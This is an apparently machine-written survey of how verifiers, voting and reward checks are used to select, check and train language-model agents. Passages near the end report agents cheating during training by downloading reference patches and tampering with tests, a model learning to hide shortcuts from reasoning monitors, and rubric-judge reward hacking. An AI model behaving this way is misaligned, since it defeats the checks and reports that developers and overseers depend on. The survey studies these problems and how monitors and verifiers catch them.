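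Running dozens of large models on every answer takes a lot of computation, so the researchers trained a single verifier with about 400 million parameters to predict Weaver's output. It reads the question and an answer together and returns a probability that the answer is correct. After training on 80% of the questions in a dataset, it scored 71.8% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 73.2% for the full system in the same experiment. After training on only 5%, it scored 42.6%, no better than submitting the first answer. Saad-Falcon and colleagues report a saving of up to 99.97% of the computation for verification, although their figures per question, 35.35 and 1.01 exaFLOPs, imply a saving of about 97%. The small verifier learned from questions of the same kind as those in the test, so a developer would probably have to train a new one for a different task.

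### Testing the independence assumption

Weaver's estimates depend on the assumption that verifiers' errors are independent. If two verifiers often accept the same wrong answers, the method treats their agreement as evidence of accuracy and gives both too much weight. Saad-Falcon and colleagues report an average correlation of only about 0.03 between verifiers' scores. This figure does not test the assumption, because it is calculated over correct and wrong answers together. Across both kinds of answer, two good verifiers' scores should correlate even if their errors are independent. In the example above, the correlation between A and B would be 0.42.

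In *FUSE*, Lee, Ma and colleagues (2026) used Weaver's data to test a closely related method, which also infers verifiers' accuracy from their agreement and weights them as if their errors were independent. It did worse than a plain average in 7 of 10 settings, and the researchers found correlations between verifiers even after separating correct answers from wrong ones. This is evidence against the independence assumption more than against Weaver itself, which also uses labels to set thresholds. Iyengar found that many wrong answers in the same data fooled most of the judges, which also suggests that their errors are not independent.

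Lee and colleagues' own method, FUSE, uses no labels and relies less on the verifiers making independent errors. If the errors of any three verifiers are independent, the ratio of their three-way covariance to the covariance of two of them depends only on the third. FUSE adjusts the verifiers' thresholds to bring their scores as close as possible to this pattern. It then estimates each verifier's accuracy, uses every group of three to calculate the probability that an attempt is correct, and averages these probabilities. The averages serve as provisional labels for training the final combination. FUSE was competitive with Weaver. It beat plain averaging in every setting in the main comparison except problems proposed for the International Mathematical Olympiad, where plain averaging was already close to the best possible combination.

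Iyengar also tried selecting answers by the combined Weaver scores in the public data release. With 4 to 64 attempts, this gave 86% to 93% on MATH-500, compared with about 81% for selection by judges. On GPQA it gave about 43%, less than the 46% to 49% from a single judge call and far below the 72.1% that Saad-Falcon and colleagues report for GPQA Diamond. Iyengar does not explain the difference, and the released scores may not match those of the revised system. A developer should therefore test a combined score on the intended task before relying on it.

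### Dividing a budget between attempts and checks

Every check uses resources that could have gone to another attempt. Suppose an attempt and a judge call each use one unit, and the budget is 64 units per task. The system can make 32 attempts with one call per attempt, but only six with nine calls per attempt.

Iyengar's planner, SPLIT, chooses this division from a pilot, a set of tasks with several labelled attempts each. From the pilot it estimates how difficulty varies between tasks, how often the verifier errs, and how far mistakes overlap. It then applies the success formula to every option and picks the one with the highest predicted success. The options cover which generators to use, how many attempts to make, how many judge calls to buy and how strict to make the threshold. The table shows how far each rule fell short of the best division in hindsight, in percentage points, on tasks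 outside the pilot:

| Rule | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| SPLIT | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| SPLIT, assuming independent judge calls | 0.23 | 0.53 |
| Always one judge call | 0.10 | 2.58 |
| Always nine judge calls | 1.69 | 3.84 |
| Attempts grow faster than checks as the budget rises | 0.05 | 1.20 |

The simple growth rule in the last row was marginally better than SPLIT on MATH-500.

Always using the strongest model can also be a mistake. In a test on MATH with a simulated verifier, this rule fell 12 points short on average, because the smallest budgets didn't allow even one attempt by the largest model. With a budget of 4 units, SPLIT instead used three attempts by an 8-billion-parameter model and solved 36% of the problems. Mixing models helped less than it would have if their failures were independent, because they tend to fail on the same problems. For one pair of models, the gain was 1.6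 points instead of 5.

SPLIT did not always clearly beat simple rules. On programming problems with real tests, SPLIT fell 0.62 points short and the strongest model fell 0.94 short, a difference that could be due to chance. When Iyengar priced tokens from all models equally, always using the strongest model beat SPLIT by half a point. SPLIT also needs a pilot that resembles the tasks and generators in use.

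If a system would otherwise choose at random among the attempts its verifier accepts, it can save money without a better plan by stopping at the first accepted attempt. In simulations on programming problems, this cut costs by 5% to 25% and left the success rate almost unchanged. Spending the savings on unsolved tasks raised the success rate by about half a percentage point.

### Selecting software agents' patches

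Iyengar also tested SPLIT on real agent runs. A 32-billion-parameter agent made 22 attempts at each of 492 issues from SWE-bench Verified, and a language model read each attempt and estimated the probability that its patch was correct. SPLIT then set the minimum probability for accepting a patch when the agent had 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 attempts.

SPLIT ignored the verifier when there was only one attempt, used a lenient threshold with two, and used a stricter one with four or more. On average it fell 0.33 points short of the best threshold in hindsight, compared with 2.62 points for a fixed threshold of 0.5 and 3.58 for submitting a random attempt. SPLIT did well because it let the verifier's error rates vary between issues. This mattered because the verifier was more lenient on easy issues. A version with the same error rates for every issue fell 2.36 points short, hardly better than the fixed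 threshold. When the planner had to choose between the two versions itself, the shortfall was 0.56 points.

The simpler method of submitting the patch with the highest probability matched the best of these thresholds when there was one attempt and beat all of them when there were more. With 16 attempts, it beat the best fixed threshold by 4.4 points. SPLIT's forecasts of how this method would improve with more attempts were off by an average of 3.3 points, compared with 1.6 for a simple power-law curve extended from the pilot.

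Software agents' patches can also go through several different checks. Han, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *LatentSift*, describe a procedure that open-source agents use to select from 16 attempts:

1. A language model reads every trajectory, scores it and keeps the best half.
2. The project's existing tests show whether a patch breaks something.
3. New tests, written by another model, provide further evidence.
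4. The language model's scores decide between the patches that remain.

With the agent DeepSWE-Preview, this procedure solved 59.3% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified. Checking used about 1.04 million tokens per issue, more than the roughly 850,000 the agent used to produce the 16 attempts. The language model that read the trajectories used four-fifths of those checking tokens.

Han and colleagues replaced the first reading with a filter that uses the generator's internal activations, which the system computes anyway while producing the attempts. The filter compares these activations with those from 1,383 successful and 1,383 failed training runs, and a small trained scorer supplies half of the final score. The checking cost fell by 62%, and the success rate rose to 60.1%, with about four more issues solved out of 500. With another agent, R2E-Gym, the filter did worse than the best of four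 language-model verifiers, at 47.7% against 49.7%. Only developers with access to the generator's activations can use this method.

Comparing patches with each other takes less compute, but *EGSS* (2026), a paper on software agents, points out that voting fails when several attempts arrive at the same plausible but wrong fix. *SWE-Master* (2026) instead uses a model to simulate running the tests on each patch, and submits the patch with the best simulated result. It reports success rates close to coverage without running each patch in a real environment.

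## Checking each step of a long task

Choosing among complete attempts works only if at least one of them is right, which becomes very unlikely as a task gets longer. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent. It completes 100 steps without a mistake 37% of the time, but 1,000 steps only 0.004% of the time, or about once in 23,000 attempts. A system that checks each step as the agent takes it can correct a mistake before later steps build on it.

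Success also declines over real tasks, although their steps are not independent. In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) gave coding agents 69 chains of 5 to 15 engineering requests, each starting from the code the agent left after the previous one. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of nine models, passed 56.8% of the steps but completed the whole chain in only 18.5% of its runs. Across all models, a step passed 70.2% of the time if the previous step had passed and 14.1% if it had failed. This is partly because some chains are harder and some models weaker, but an agent that builds on its own faulty code also starts the next step at a disadvantage.

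### Voting on a million steps

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used a system called MAKER to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes 1,048,575 (2²⁰ − 1) moves.

MAKER uses separate model calls for every move. Each call receives the solution strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. It returns the next move and the resulting position, which the system passes to the next step. No call has to read a long history, and long histories tend to make models less accurate. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) measured this effect on a bookkeeping task, where a chain of agents that each handled five transactions and passed on a summary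 beat a single agent at totals of 20, 50 and 100 transactions.

For each move, MAKER samples replies until one answer has k more votes than any other. Suppose each reply is correct with probability p and only one wrong answer competes. Every sequence of votes in which the correct answer wins has a mirror image in which the wrong answer wins. The winning sequence contains k more correct votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as its mirror image. Therefore

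P(the correct answer wins) = pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

A task with s steps succeeds only if all s votes do:

P(the whole task succeeds) = [1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ]⁻ˢ

To succeed with probability t, the system needs a lead of at least

k = ln(t^(−1/s) − 1) / ln((1 − p)/p), rounded up

The table shows what this means for a million steps when each reply is right 99% of the time:

| Lead required (k) | Chance that one vote goes wrong | Chance that all million votes go right | Average calls per step |
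|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | almost 0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | almost 0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 36% | 3.1 |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% | 4.1 |

One more vote per step raises the chance of success from 36% to 99%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a billion steps would need a lead of just six for a 95% chance of success. This depends on keeping the subtasks small. A reply that covers 1,000 moves would almost never be entirely right, so the system would have to sample a huge number of replies before enough agreed.

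MAKER also discards replies that are badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. Short replies were wrong about one time in a thousand, but those longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about one time in ten. Such long replies were rare, so discarding them hardly changed the average error rate. The main benefit was fewer steps where the first two votes were both wrong, a kind of repeated error that voting is bad at correcting.

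For the full run, Meyerson and colleagues used the small model gpt-4.1-mini and required a lead of three votes. In two earlier test runs on the same 10,000 steps, the model had got no step wrong in both. The full run finished without an error. Most steps needed three votes, although one took 18 rounds.

The system used voting instead of a verifier. It accepted whichever answer the model gave most consistently, and no program checked whether the move was right. The puzzle also suited the method unusually well. The prompt supplied the strategy, and the researchers knew in advance how to divide the task into steps. They could compute the right answer to every step, so they could measure the model's error rate and choose k before the run. The position of the disks contained everything the next call needed. A handoff as reliable as a vote with a lead of three would lose essential information only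 about once in a million times, and a summary of a half-finished software project is unlikely to be that reliable.

### Steps that the model usually gets wrong

If the model is right less than half the time on a step, voting makes the result worse. With one competing wrong answer and a model that is right 40% of the time, voting until one answer leads by three votes selects the right answer 23% of the time, and requiring a lead of ten reduces this to 2%. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found such steps in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two blocks of n checkers swap places along a strip of 2n + 1 cells. The models almost never failed on most moves, but o4-mini failed more than half the time on a few moves once n reached 12. One such move is enough to ruin a run, because each call receives only the current position and so cannot detect an earlier mistake.

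LEAD asks the model for the next move several times and accepts the move if all the replies agree. If they disagree, it has the model predict eight moves ahead, starting both from the current position and from the previous one. It discards any prediction that contradicts a move already made, then chooses the current move by a vote among the remaining predictions. Starting from an earlier position can help the model get a move right. On its hardest move with n = 15, GPT-5.2 was right 50% of the time when it started at that move, 74% when it started one move earlier, and 100% two moves earlier.

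The table shows how often o4-mini solved the whole puzzle:

| Method | n = 11 | n = 12 | n = 13 | Tokens per run at n = 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call per move | 14% | 0% | 0% | 0.5 million |
| Voting with a lead of three | 76% | 16% | 0% | 1.5 million |
| LEAD | 100% | 56% | 76% | 7.0 million |

LEAD takes a lot of compute for a puzzle that has only 195 moves at n = 13. It also did worse than voting in one case, where Qwen3-235B-Thinking solved 84% of puzzles with LEAD and 100% with voting. Its shortcut fails if the model gives the same wrong answer every time. This happened so often on the largest puzzles given to GPT-5.2 and Qwen that Pushkin and Abbé had to raise the number of initial votes to 70.

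Different moves were hard for different models, so a vote among several models might help if their errors are not too strongly correlated. Checking the length of the strip might also help, and would take less computation. On its hardest moves, o4-mini usually left a checker out of a long row of identical ones, while GPT-5.2 usually added one. Both mistakes change the strip's length, so a one-line program could detect them, and the system could ask the model again until it got a strip of the right length. Pushkin and Abbé ruled out such tools because they wanted to measure what the models could do without help.

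### Planners that write the checks

Most tasks do not come divided into steps, so a model has to plan them and decide what each should produce. *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces VeriMAP, a system in which the planner also writes the checks. For each subtask, the planner names the inputs and outputs, then writes Python tests, criteria for a model judge, or both. A cheaper model carries out the subtask, and its output must pass every check. If the output fails, the model receives the reasons and tries again, up to three times by default. If it still fails, the planner writes a new plan and the work starts over.

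One problem asked for a value of x that could not solve an equation, whatever the value of the unknown a. The cheaper model answered −2 and 2, because both made the denominator zero in its formula for a. A general model judge accepted this reasoning. The planner's Python test substituted each answer into the original equation and showed that −2 is always a solution. With that feedback, the model corrected its answer to 2.

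The table compares methods on difficult programming tasks and olympiad mathematics, with GPT-4.1 as the planner and GPT-4o mini doing the work:

| Method | Programming (BigCodeBench-Hard) | Mathematics (Olympiads) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 alone, with tools | 36.5% | 40.8% |
| Plan without checks | 28.4% | 21.4% |
| Plan with a general judge | 28.4% | 29.0% |
| VeriMAP | 40.5% | 41.2% |

The planner's checks were much better than a general judge, but on mathematics they did little more than offset the loss from giving the work to a weaker model. The benefit was clearer with o3 as the planner, with a score of 68.4% compared with 58.6% for o3 alone. On questions that required searching news articles, where most checks were criteria for a judge to apply, o3's plans scored lower with its own checks (55.8%) than with the general judge (65.8%).

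Even on mathematics, the checks missed most errors. Xu and colleagues report a false positive rate of 55.4% on the olympiad problems, apparently as a share of all problems. VeriMAP answered 58.8% of the problems wrongly, so if that reading is right, nearly all of its wrong answers passed the checks. On the programming tasks, the planner's checks accepted wrong programs on 23.0% of tasks, compared with 71.6% for the judge. But they also rejected correct programs on 21.6% of tasks, while the judge rejected no correct programs. A planner that misinterprets the task can write the same mistake into both the plan and the checks.

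### Backtracking with an imperfect verifier

A process verifier can also score unfinished work by estimating how likely it is to end well. The simplest way to use these scores is to choose each continuation in proportion to the model's probability multiplied by the verifier's score. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows that small errors in the scores can accumulate with this method. In one example, a generator writes random strings of the letters *a*, *b* and *c*, and any string without a *c* is correct. With a perfect verifier, the generator would choose *a* and *b* equally often. If the verifier's score is 10% too high for every string ending in *a*, the generator chooses *a* 52.4% of the time. A string of 10,000 letters would then contain about 5,240 *a*'s instead of about 5,000, aரப்surplus that would almost never occur with a perfect verifier.

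Their algorithm, VGB, can also go back and erase the last piece of text. At each turn it stays where it is with probability one half. Otherwise it chooses between going back and the possible continuations, using these weights:

weight of going back = score of the current text

weight of a continuation = model's probability of it × score of the longer text

Suppose the current text has a score of 0.3 and the model gives two possible continuations equal probability. If their scores are 0.1 and 0.5, their weights are 0.05 and 0.25. These add up to the current score, so when VGB moves, it goes back half the time. If both continuations score only 0.1, their weights add up to 0.1, and it goes back three-quarters of the time. A low score for the next step thus makes the algorithm more likely to undo the step before it, which also helps when the verifier detects a mistake one step late.

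Rohatgi and colleagues prove that errors in the intermediate scores no longer accumulate with length if every intermediate score is within a fixed factor of the true value and the score of the finished text is exact. The finished texts then follow the intended distribution as closely as the developer wants. The running time grows roughly with the cube of the length in the basic version, or the square in an improved one. A weaker guarantee holds if the scores are accurate only on average.

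The experiments used small models. When Qwen-2.5-0.5B wrote test cases for a Python function, VGB matched the intended distribution of test-case lengths more closely than the method without backtracking, with an error of 70 instead of 92. The two methods produced about the same mix of data types and share of distinct test cases. In most of the experiments, the improvement required extra computation.

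VGB can erase text freely, but an agent may already have changed a database or sent a message. In *Verify–Backtrack Loop* (2026), the agent returns to an earlier plan but its past actions are not undone, so it has to plan again from the current state. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores both the agent's context and its environment to a checkpoint, which improved success on long tasks. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) also restores the environment but keeps what the agent learned from the failed branch, and reports gains of up to 6.57 percentage points. These checkpoints suit sandboxes, but they cannot recall an email or payment already sent, so a verifier must check such actions before the agent takes them.

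### When to check an agent's next action

Checking every action can cost more than it gains. Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Verifier*, trained a model with about 4 billion parameters to score a coding agent's next action. If the score is high enough, the agent goes ahead. If it is low, the agent proposes alternatives, and the small model chooses among them. The researchers compared this with checking every action on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified:

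| Method | MiniMax-M2.7: solved | Cost | DeepSeek-V4-Flash: solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No verifier | 75.5% | 1.00 | 72.6% | 1.00 |
| Every action, agent's own model as verifier | 75.3% | 3.35 | 72.7% | 3.99 |
| Every action, small untrained verifier | 76.4% | 2.26 | 72.5% | 2.03 |
| Selected actions, SWE-Verifier | 77.2% | 1.09 | 74.3% | 1.13 |

SWE-Verifier compared alternatives on fewer than 4% of actions. It solved eight or nine more tasks out of 500, but results varied by about a percentage point between runs of the same method, so the evidence for a benefit is modest. The cost figures treat the small verifier as free to run. The evidence against checking every action is stronger, since doing so cost two to four times as much for little or no gain.

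Checking more often sometimes made the agent solve fewer tasks. On 202 tasks with more variable results, the agent solved 68.5% without a verifier. A version of SWE-Verifier trained only to give scores raised this to 72.3% when it intervened on 0.47% of actions, but lowered it to 67.2% when it intervened on all of them. Zou and colleagues suggest that this verifier had learned from clearly different actions, while an agent's own alternatives often differ only slightly. The largest loss came when they told the agent that a verifier would choose among its proposals and asked it to make them diverse. It then solved 69% to 70% of all 500 tasks instead of 75.5%, apparently because inventing alternatives disrupted how it normally worked.

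Timing mattered as well as frequency. In single preliminary runs, checking every fifth action gave 75.0%, while checking only the last phase of each attempt gave 76.6%. All of these verifiers were models judging which action looked better, so the results are not evidence against exact checks that need little compute, such as a program that compares every payment with a limit.

### Approved steps that add up to a forbidden result

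Even a perfect check of every step can miss a violation that no single step contains. Suppose a company limits each payment to $500 and total payments to $1,000 a day. An agent makes five payments of $400. Each passes the $500 limit, but together they come to $2,000. A more accurate check of individual payments would not help, because the amount of one payment does not reveal what the agent has already spent. The check has to carry state, in this case a running total:

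approve if amount ≤ $500 and (spent today + amount) ≤ $1,000

This rule approves two payments and blocks the third, which would bring the total to $1,200.

In *Compositional Policy Violations*, Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) describe related failures that occur even when nobody is trying to evade the rules. In one invented case, an insurer requires a manager to review any customer with more than $250,000 in past losses. The system checks a customer's file when it shows $210,000 and approves the customer for an automatic quote. A later document adds $75,000, but the system doesn't repeat the check. In another case, a customer needs review if the file contains three or more problems. It starts with four, but successive steps reclassify or merge three of them, each with a reasonable justification, so the final check counts only one. Kurady and colleagues recommend recalculating such quantities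 from the original records just before the decision takes effect, because a total based on the agents' own summaries would rely on the same judgements.

A running total can still fail if several agents act at once, a problem that *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) addresses. If $400 has been paid out and two agents each request another $400 at the same moment, both checks may read the old total and approve the requests. The system therefore has to reserve the money as part of each check, before another check can read the total.

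State can also include what the agent has read. *Sapien* (2026) gives the example of a request to refund whoever sent the user money last week. A fixed list of permitted tools would let the agent send any amount to anyone. Sapien's rule requires the agent to look up last week's transactions first, then permits a payment only if its recipient and amount match a sender and an amount listed there. In *PolicyGuide* (2026), a model judges the whole conversation before each of the agent's replies, but ordinary code records which requirements the agent has met, so the record does not depend on the model's memory.

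Some rules depend on facts that the agent never sees. Wu and Gong (2026), in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, simulate each proposed action on a map of the organisation's data and check whether the result would break a rule. Their system judged 93.0% of cases correctly under favourable conditions, where it had the relevant facts. A formal proof can go further and show that no permitted sequence of actions breaks a rule.

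### Retesting earlier work

An agent can also undo earlier work that was correct when it was checked. Most of the verifiers in *Multi-step SWE* therefore test the new requirement and retest what earlier steps established. They can't always keep the old tests unchanged, because a new requirement may deliberately change old behaviour. In one task, an agent builds an interpreter for the programming language Lua and updates it from version 5.1 to 5.5. Version 5.3 changes some numerical results, so the verifier has to expect the new results from that version on.

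The agents often did not test thoroughly enough. Even when an agent reported that a step was complete and mentioned no shortcomings, the step failed 57% of the time. Agents typically stopped once the public tests or their own tests passed. In a web-page layout task, Claude Fable 5.1 passed every public test but sized some elements wrongly. The public tests included only two such cases, while the hidden tests included 22.

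In successful runs, agents more often compared their work with something they had not written. In one migration task, GPT-6 Astra upgraded a software library without being asked, which changed how the application handled two web requests. In another run, an agent made the same upgrade, compared the application's behaviour with the original's, noticed the difference and reversed the change.

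## Training agents on verifiers' verdicts

Catching an agent's mistake in one run doesn't make the agent less likely to repeat it in the next. Training on verifiers' verdicts changes the model so that it makes fewer mistakes. But the model also learns whatever the verifier wrongly accepts, and it makes thousands of attempts during training, any of which could exploit the verifier's errors.

### From verdicts to an update

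Much of the recent research uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. Each training step has four parts:

1. The model makes several attempts at the same task, often eight or sixteen.
2. The verifier gives each attempt a reward, such as 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.
3. The algorithm compares each reward with the group's average to calculate the attempt's advantage.
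4. The algorithm adjusts the model slightly, making attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative one less likely.

The advantage is

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

A larger advantage produces a larger change, up to a limit that keeps training stable. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a task and two are correct. The table shows how the verifier's errors alter the advantages:

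| Verdicts | Correct and accepted | Correct but rejected | Wrong but accepted | Wrong and rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | +1.73 | – | – | −0.58 |
| One false acceptance | +1.29 | – | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| One false rejection | +2.65 | −0.38 | – | −0.38 |
| Both correct attempts rejected | – | 0 | – | 0 |

After a false acceptance, the algorithm encourages the wrong attempt as strongly as the two correct ones, and encourages those two less than it should. After a false rejection, it discourages one correct attempt and encourages the other correct attempt more. If the verifier rejects both correct attempts, all eight rewards are equal and the group has no effect on training.

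False acceptances have the largest effect on tasks the model cannot solve. If all eight attempts are wrong and the verifier accepts one, that attempt's advantage is +2.65, the highest possible in a group of eight. Without that error, the model would have learned nothing from the task.

The algorithm applies the same advantage to everything the model did in an attempt, so it also discourages the useful steps in a failed run. A simpler method, rejection sampling fine-tuning, discards rejected attempts and trains the model to imitate the rest. A false rejection then removes only one training example, but a false acceptance still trains the model to imitate a failed attempt.

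### Errors that affect a whole group

A verifier's random errors largely cancel out over many attempts, but a mistake it repeats on most of a group does not. Suppose all eight attempts at a problem are correct, but two write the answer as √2/2 and six as 1/√2. A verifier that compares text with the official answer, √2/2, accepts two and rejects six. The accepted attempts get an advantage of +1.73 and the rejected ones −0.58, so the model learns which notation to use instead of learning mathematics.

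Xin measured this clustering of errors in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (September 2026). The small model Qwen2.5-1.5B made eight attempts at each of 24,998 mathematics problems, and rule-based verifiers compared its answers with the official ones. The correlation between errors within a group was 0.530. By the formula for effective votes, eight attempts therefore give as much information about the verifier's errors as 8 / (1 + 7 × 0.530) = 1.70 independent attempts. More attempts at the same problem could not raise this number above about 1.9.

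The correlation was close to zero for answers with units or percent signs, but 0.47 for fractions and 0.69 for square roots. This fits the explanation that attempts at one problem tend to produce answers in the same form, which the verifier then misreads repeatedly. But the figure of 0.530 also pools easy and hard problems, and differences in difficulty alone can produce such a correlation. Xin also identified errors from the rules' verdicts and the official answers, without human labels, which makes it harder to separate the verifier's mistakes from the model's.

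Xin argues that adding verifiers does not solve the problem, because the correlation is between attempts, not verifiers. If three verifiers all misread 1/√2, a majority vote rejects the same six attempts. Verifiers with different weaknesses would make such errors rarer, but each remaining error could still affect most of a group. Xin did not train a model to test this, but did show how little similar verifiers can add. When Xin recalculated the advantages with four rule-based verifiers, switching from one to another changed the sign of any attempt's advantage in at most 0.83% of groups.

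Choosing a verifier for each form of answer may work better than taking a vote. On 5,556 answers with human labels, no verifier was the most accurate on every form. A numerical comparison was right on 99.2% of short numbers, but on square roots it was less accurate than a looser text comparison or a trained model. Choosing the best verifier for each form was 97.1% accurate, but this covered only 55.6% of the answers, and Xin chose and tested the verifiers on the same labels.

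### The Qwen Team's three criteria

In June 2026 Alibaba's Qwen Team published *The Verification Horizon*, an account of the rewards it uses to train coding agents. The paper assesses a reward by three criteria. Scalability means that it is practical to produce as many verdicts as training needs. Faithfulness is how closely a verdict reflects what the user wants. Robustness means that verdicts stay accurate on unusual work, and as a model learns to obtain favourable ones.

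The Qwen Team argue that most verifiers meet only two of the three:

| Verifier | Scalability | Faithfulness | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | High | Low, because they cover few of the user's wishes | Fairly high |
| LLM judges | High | High | Low, because a stronger model can exploit them |
| Expert reviewers | Low | High | High |

The paper describes four reward designs, each for a different kind of task. They rely on tests, a judge that operates web pages, users' reactions, and an agent that evaluates whole projects.

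### Tests, a task filter and a behaviour monitor

For software repair, the reward depends on whether a patch passes tests taken from a real code change. These tests often reject valid solutions or check for something the task never mentioned, so an agent screens each task before training. It explores the code, reads the tests, and decides whether the description is clear and the tests match it. One task's entire description was "do-while loop", but its tests also required two operators unrelated to loops. Another task's test accepted only output with a spelling mistake in it.

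The Qwen Team compared this judge with human labels. The best version for checking whether tests matched descriptions recognised 87% of the matching tasks, but 24% of the tasks it approved were mismatched. Even an imperfect filter can help, because bad tasks were much more common among those a model never solved. Attempts at these tasks waste computation, and a false acceptance there has the largest effect. Training on filtered tasks improved results on two of three software benchmarks and made little difference on the third.

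An agent can also pass sound tests by cheating. Before training, the Qwen Team removed later changes from each project's history and cut off internet access for tasks that did not need it. Even so, the agent obtained a ready-made solution in 4.3% of runs, for example by downloading the developers' own patch. These runs passed the tests 72.3% of the time, compared with 60.0% for all runs, so they earned the reward more often. The agent tampered with the test setup in 8.3% of runs, but only 41.5% of those runs passed.

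The Qwen Team therefore added a behaviour monitor, which checks the agent's commands, network requests and file edits against a list of suspicious patterns. If a run matches one, such as opening the original fix, a penalty reduces its reward. After each stretch of training, another agent reviews recent runs, especially those that passed the tests or triggered the monitor, and adds any new recurring shortcut to the list.

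The table compares models trained with and without the monitor. A clean solution passes the tests without triggering the monitor, and a hacked solution passes the tests but triggers it:

| Benchmark | Clean, no monitor | Clean, with monitor | Hacked, no monitor | Hacked, with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 36.49% | 64.98% | 41.35% | 0.70% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 50.73% | 66.33% | 23.76% | 0.84% |
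| SWE-bench Pro | 33.43% | 50.27% | 20.61% | 0.13% |
| Average | 40.22% | 60.53% | 28.57% | 0.56% |

Counting clean and hacked solutions together, the share of attempts that passed the tests fell from 68.8% to 61.1%. A developer who looked only at test results would have preferred the model trained without the monitor.

The improvement in clean solutions is probably real but hard to measure, because the same monitor supplied the penalties and classified the results. If the agent learned a shortcut that was not on the list, solutions using it would count as clean. The Qwen Team report no independent audit that could detect this.

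Training can also teach a model to hide what it is doing. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small run in which training acted directly on the model's written reasoning. Hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

### Web pages, users and whole projects

Tests cannot show whether a web page looks right and is pleasant to use. The Qwen Team first tried a judge that reads the page's code and screenshots and applies a rubric with about 26 items. On 671 tasks, its ranking of eight models correlated with people's ranking at 0.81 to 0.91. But it agreed with people on only 34% to 41% of comparisons between two pages, although ties may have lowered that figure. Agreement on these comparisons matters more for training, because the algorithm compares attempts at the same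 task.

When static judges like these supplied the reward, the model learned to write longer and longer code, which raised its scores. The interactive judge is harder to exploit in this way because its verdict depends on what the page does. One model lists clicks, scrolls and form entries to test the page, a browser carries them out, and another model scores the recording against the rubric. Planning every action in advance takes less compute than having an agent decide each one in turn. Training with this judge produced higher test scores, and the code's length stayed stable. The Qwen Team also used the judge to choose the best of four pages for each task and trained a model on the chosen pages, and that model's score in a human evaluation rose from 78 to 84.

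For everyday programming, the reward is based on how the company's professional developers react. A model reads each reply in 125,528 recorded sessions and labels it positive, negative or neutral. "No, revert it" is negative, while moving on to a new request can count as approval. Excluding the opening requests, 20.0% of replies were negative and 3.5% were positive. The verdicts still come from a model, which can misread the developers.

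The training method, Span-KTO, makes work that users approved of more likely and work they rejected less likely, relative to a fixed copy of the model. The resulting model solved 59.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 54.2% for a model trained to imitate everything in the same sessions. Leaving out the work that users had complained about gave worse results than imitating everything, averaging 37.2% against 41.8% over three benchmarks, so rejected work evidently contains many steps worth learning.

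When an agent builds a whole project from a written description, no fixed set of tests can cover every possible design. The Qwen Team use an evaluating agent that turns the description into a checklist, writes and runs its own tests, and gives an overall score. Early versions often approved code after reading it without running it. Others repaired the project before scoring it, or made excuses for failed tests. With instructions against these faults, the evaluator picked the best of up to four projects on 67.4% of tasks, up from 57.9%. A longer list of prohibitions lowered the share to 59.6%.

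The evidence that this evaluator improves training is weak. A model that scored 11.4 before training reached 23.5 after imitating 9,139 runs that the evaluator approved, and 21.6 after imitating the same number of randomly chosen runs. Imitating all 19,050 available runs gave 24.8. The 1.9-point difference between approved and random runs is also smaller than the 3.6-point change between two consecutive measurements of the model trained on all the runs.

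A good evaluator for one kind of training may be a poor choice for another. Reinforcement learning needs an evaluator that ranks attempts correctly, while filtering only needs the accepted attempts to be good. Qwen 3.7 Plus picked the best project on 67.3% of tasks and DeepSeek V4 Pro on 54.5%, but the projects that DeepSeek V4 Pro approved did slightly better on the official tests.

### Rubrics as rewards

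Training on rubrics tests whether many specialised verdicts add up to a safe reward. A judge usually marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is

reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways this reward can rise without the answers improving. The judge may credit criteria that the answer does not meet, or the rubric may leave out something important. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then reassessed the answers.

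With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the reward rose sharply while the panel's scores improved much less and levelled off. At regular intervals, Mahmoud and colleagues examined the criteria that the judge had begun to credit. The share that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, this share stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. Both judges mistakenly accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, treated implied statements as explicit, and accepted a related topic in place of the required claim.

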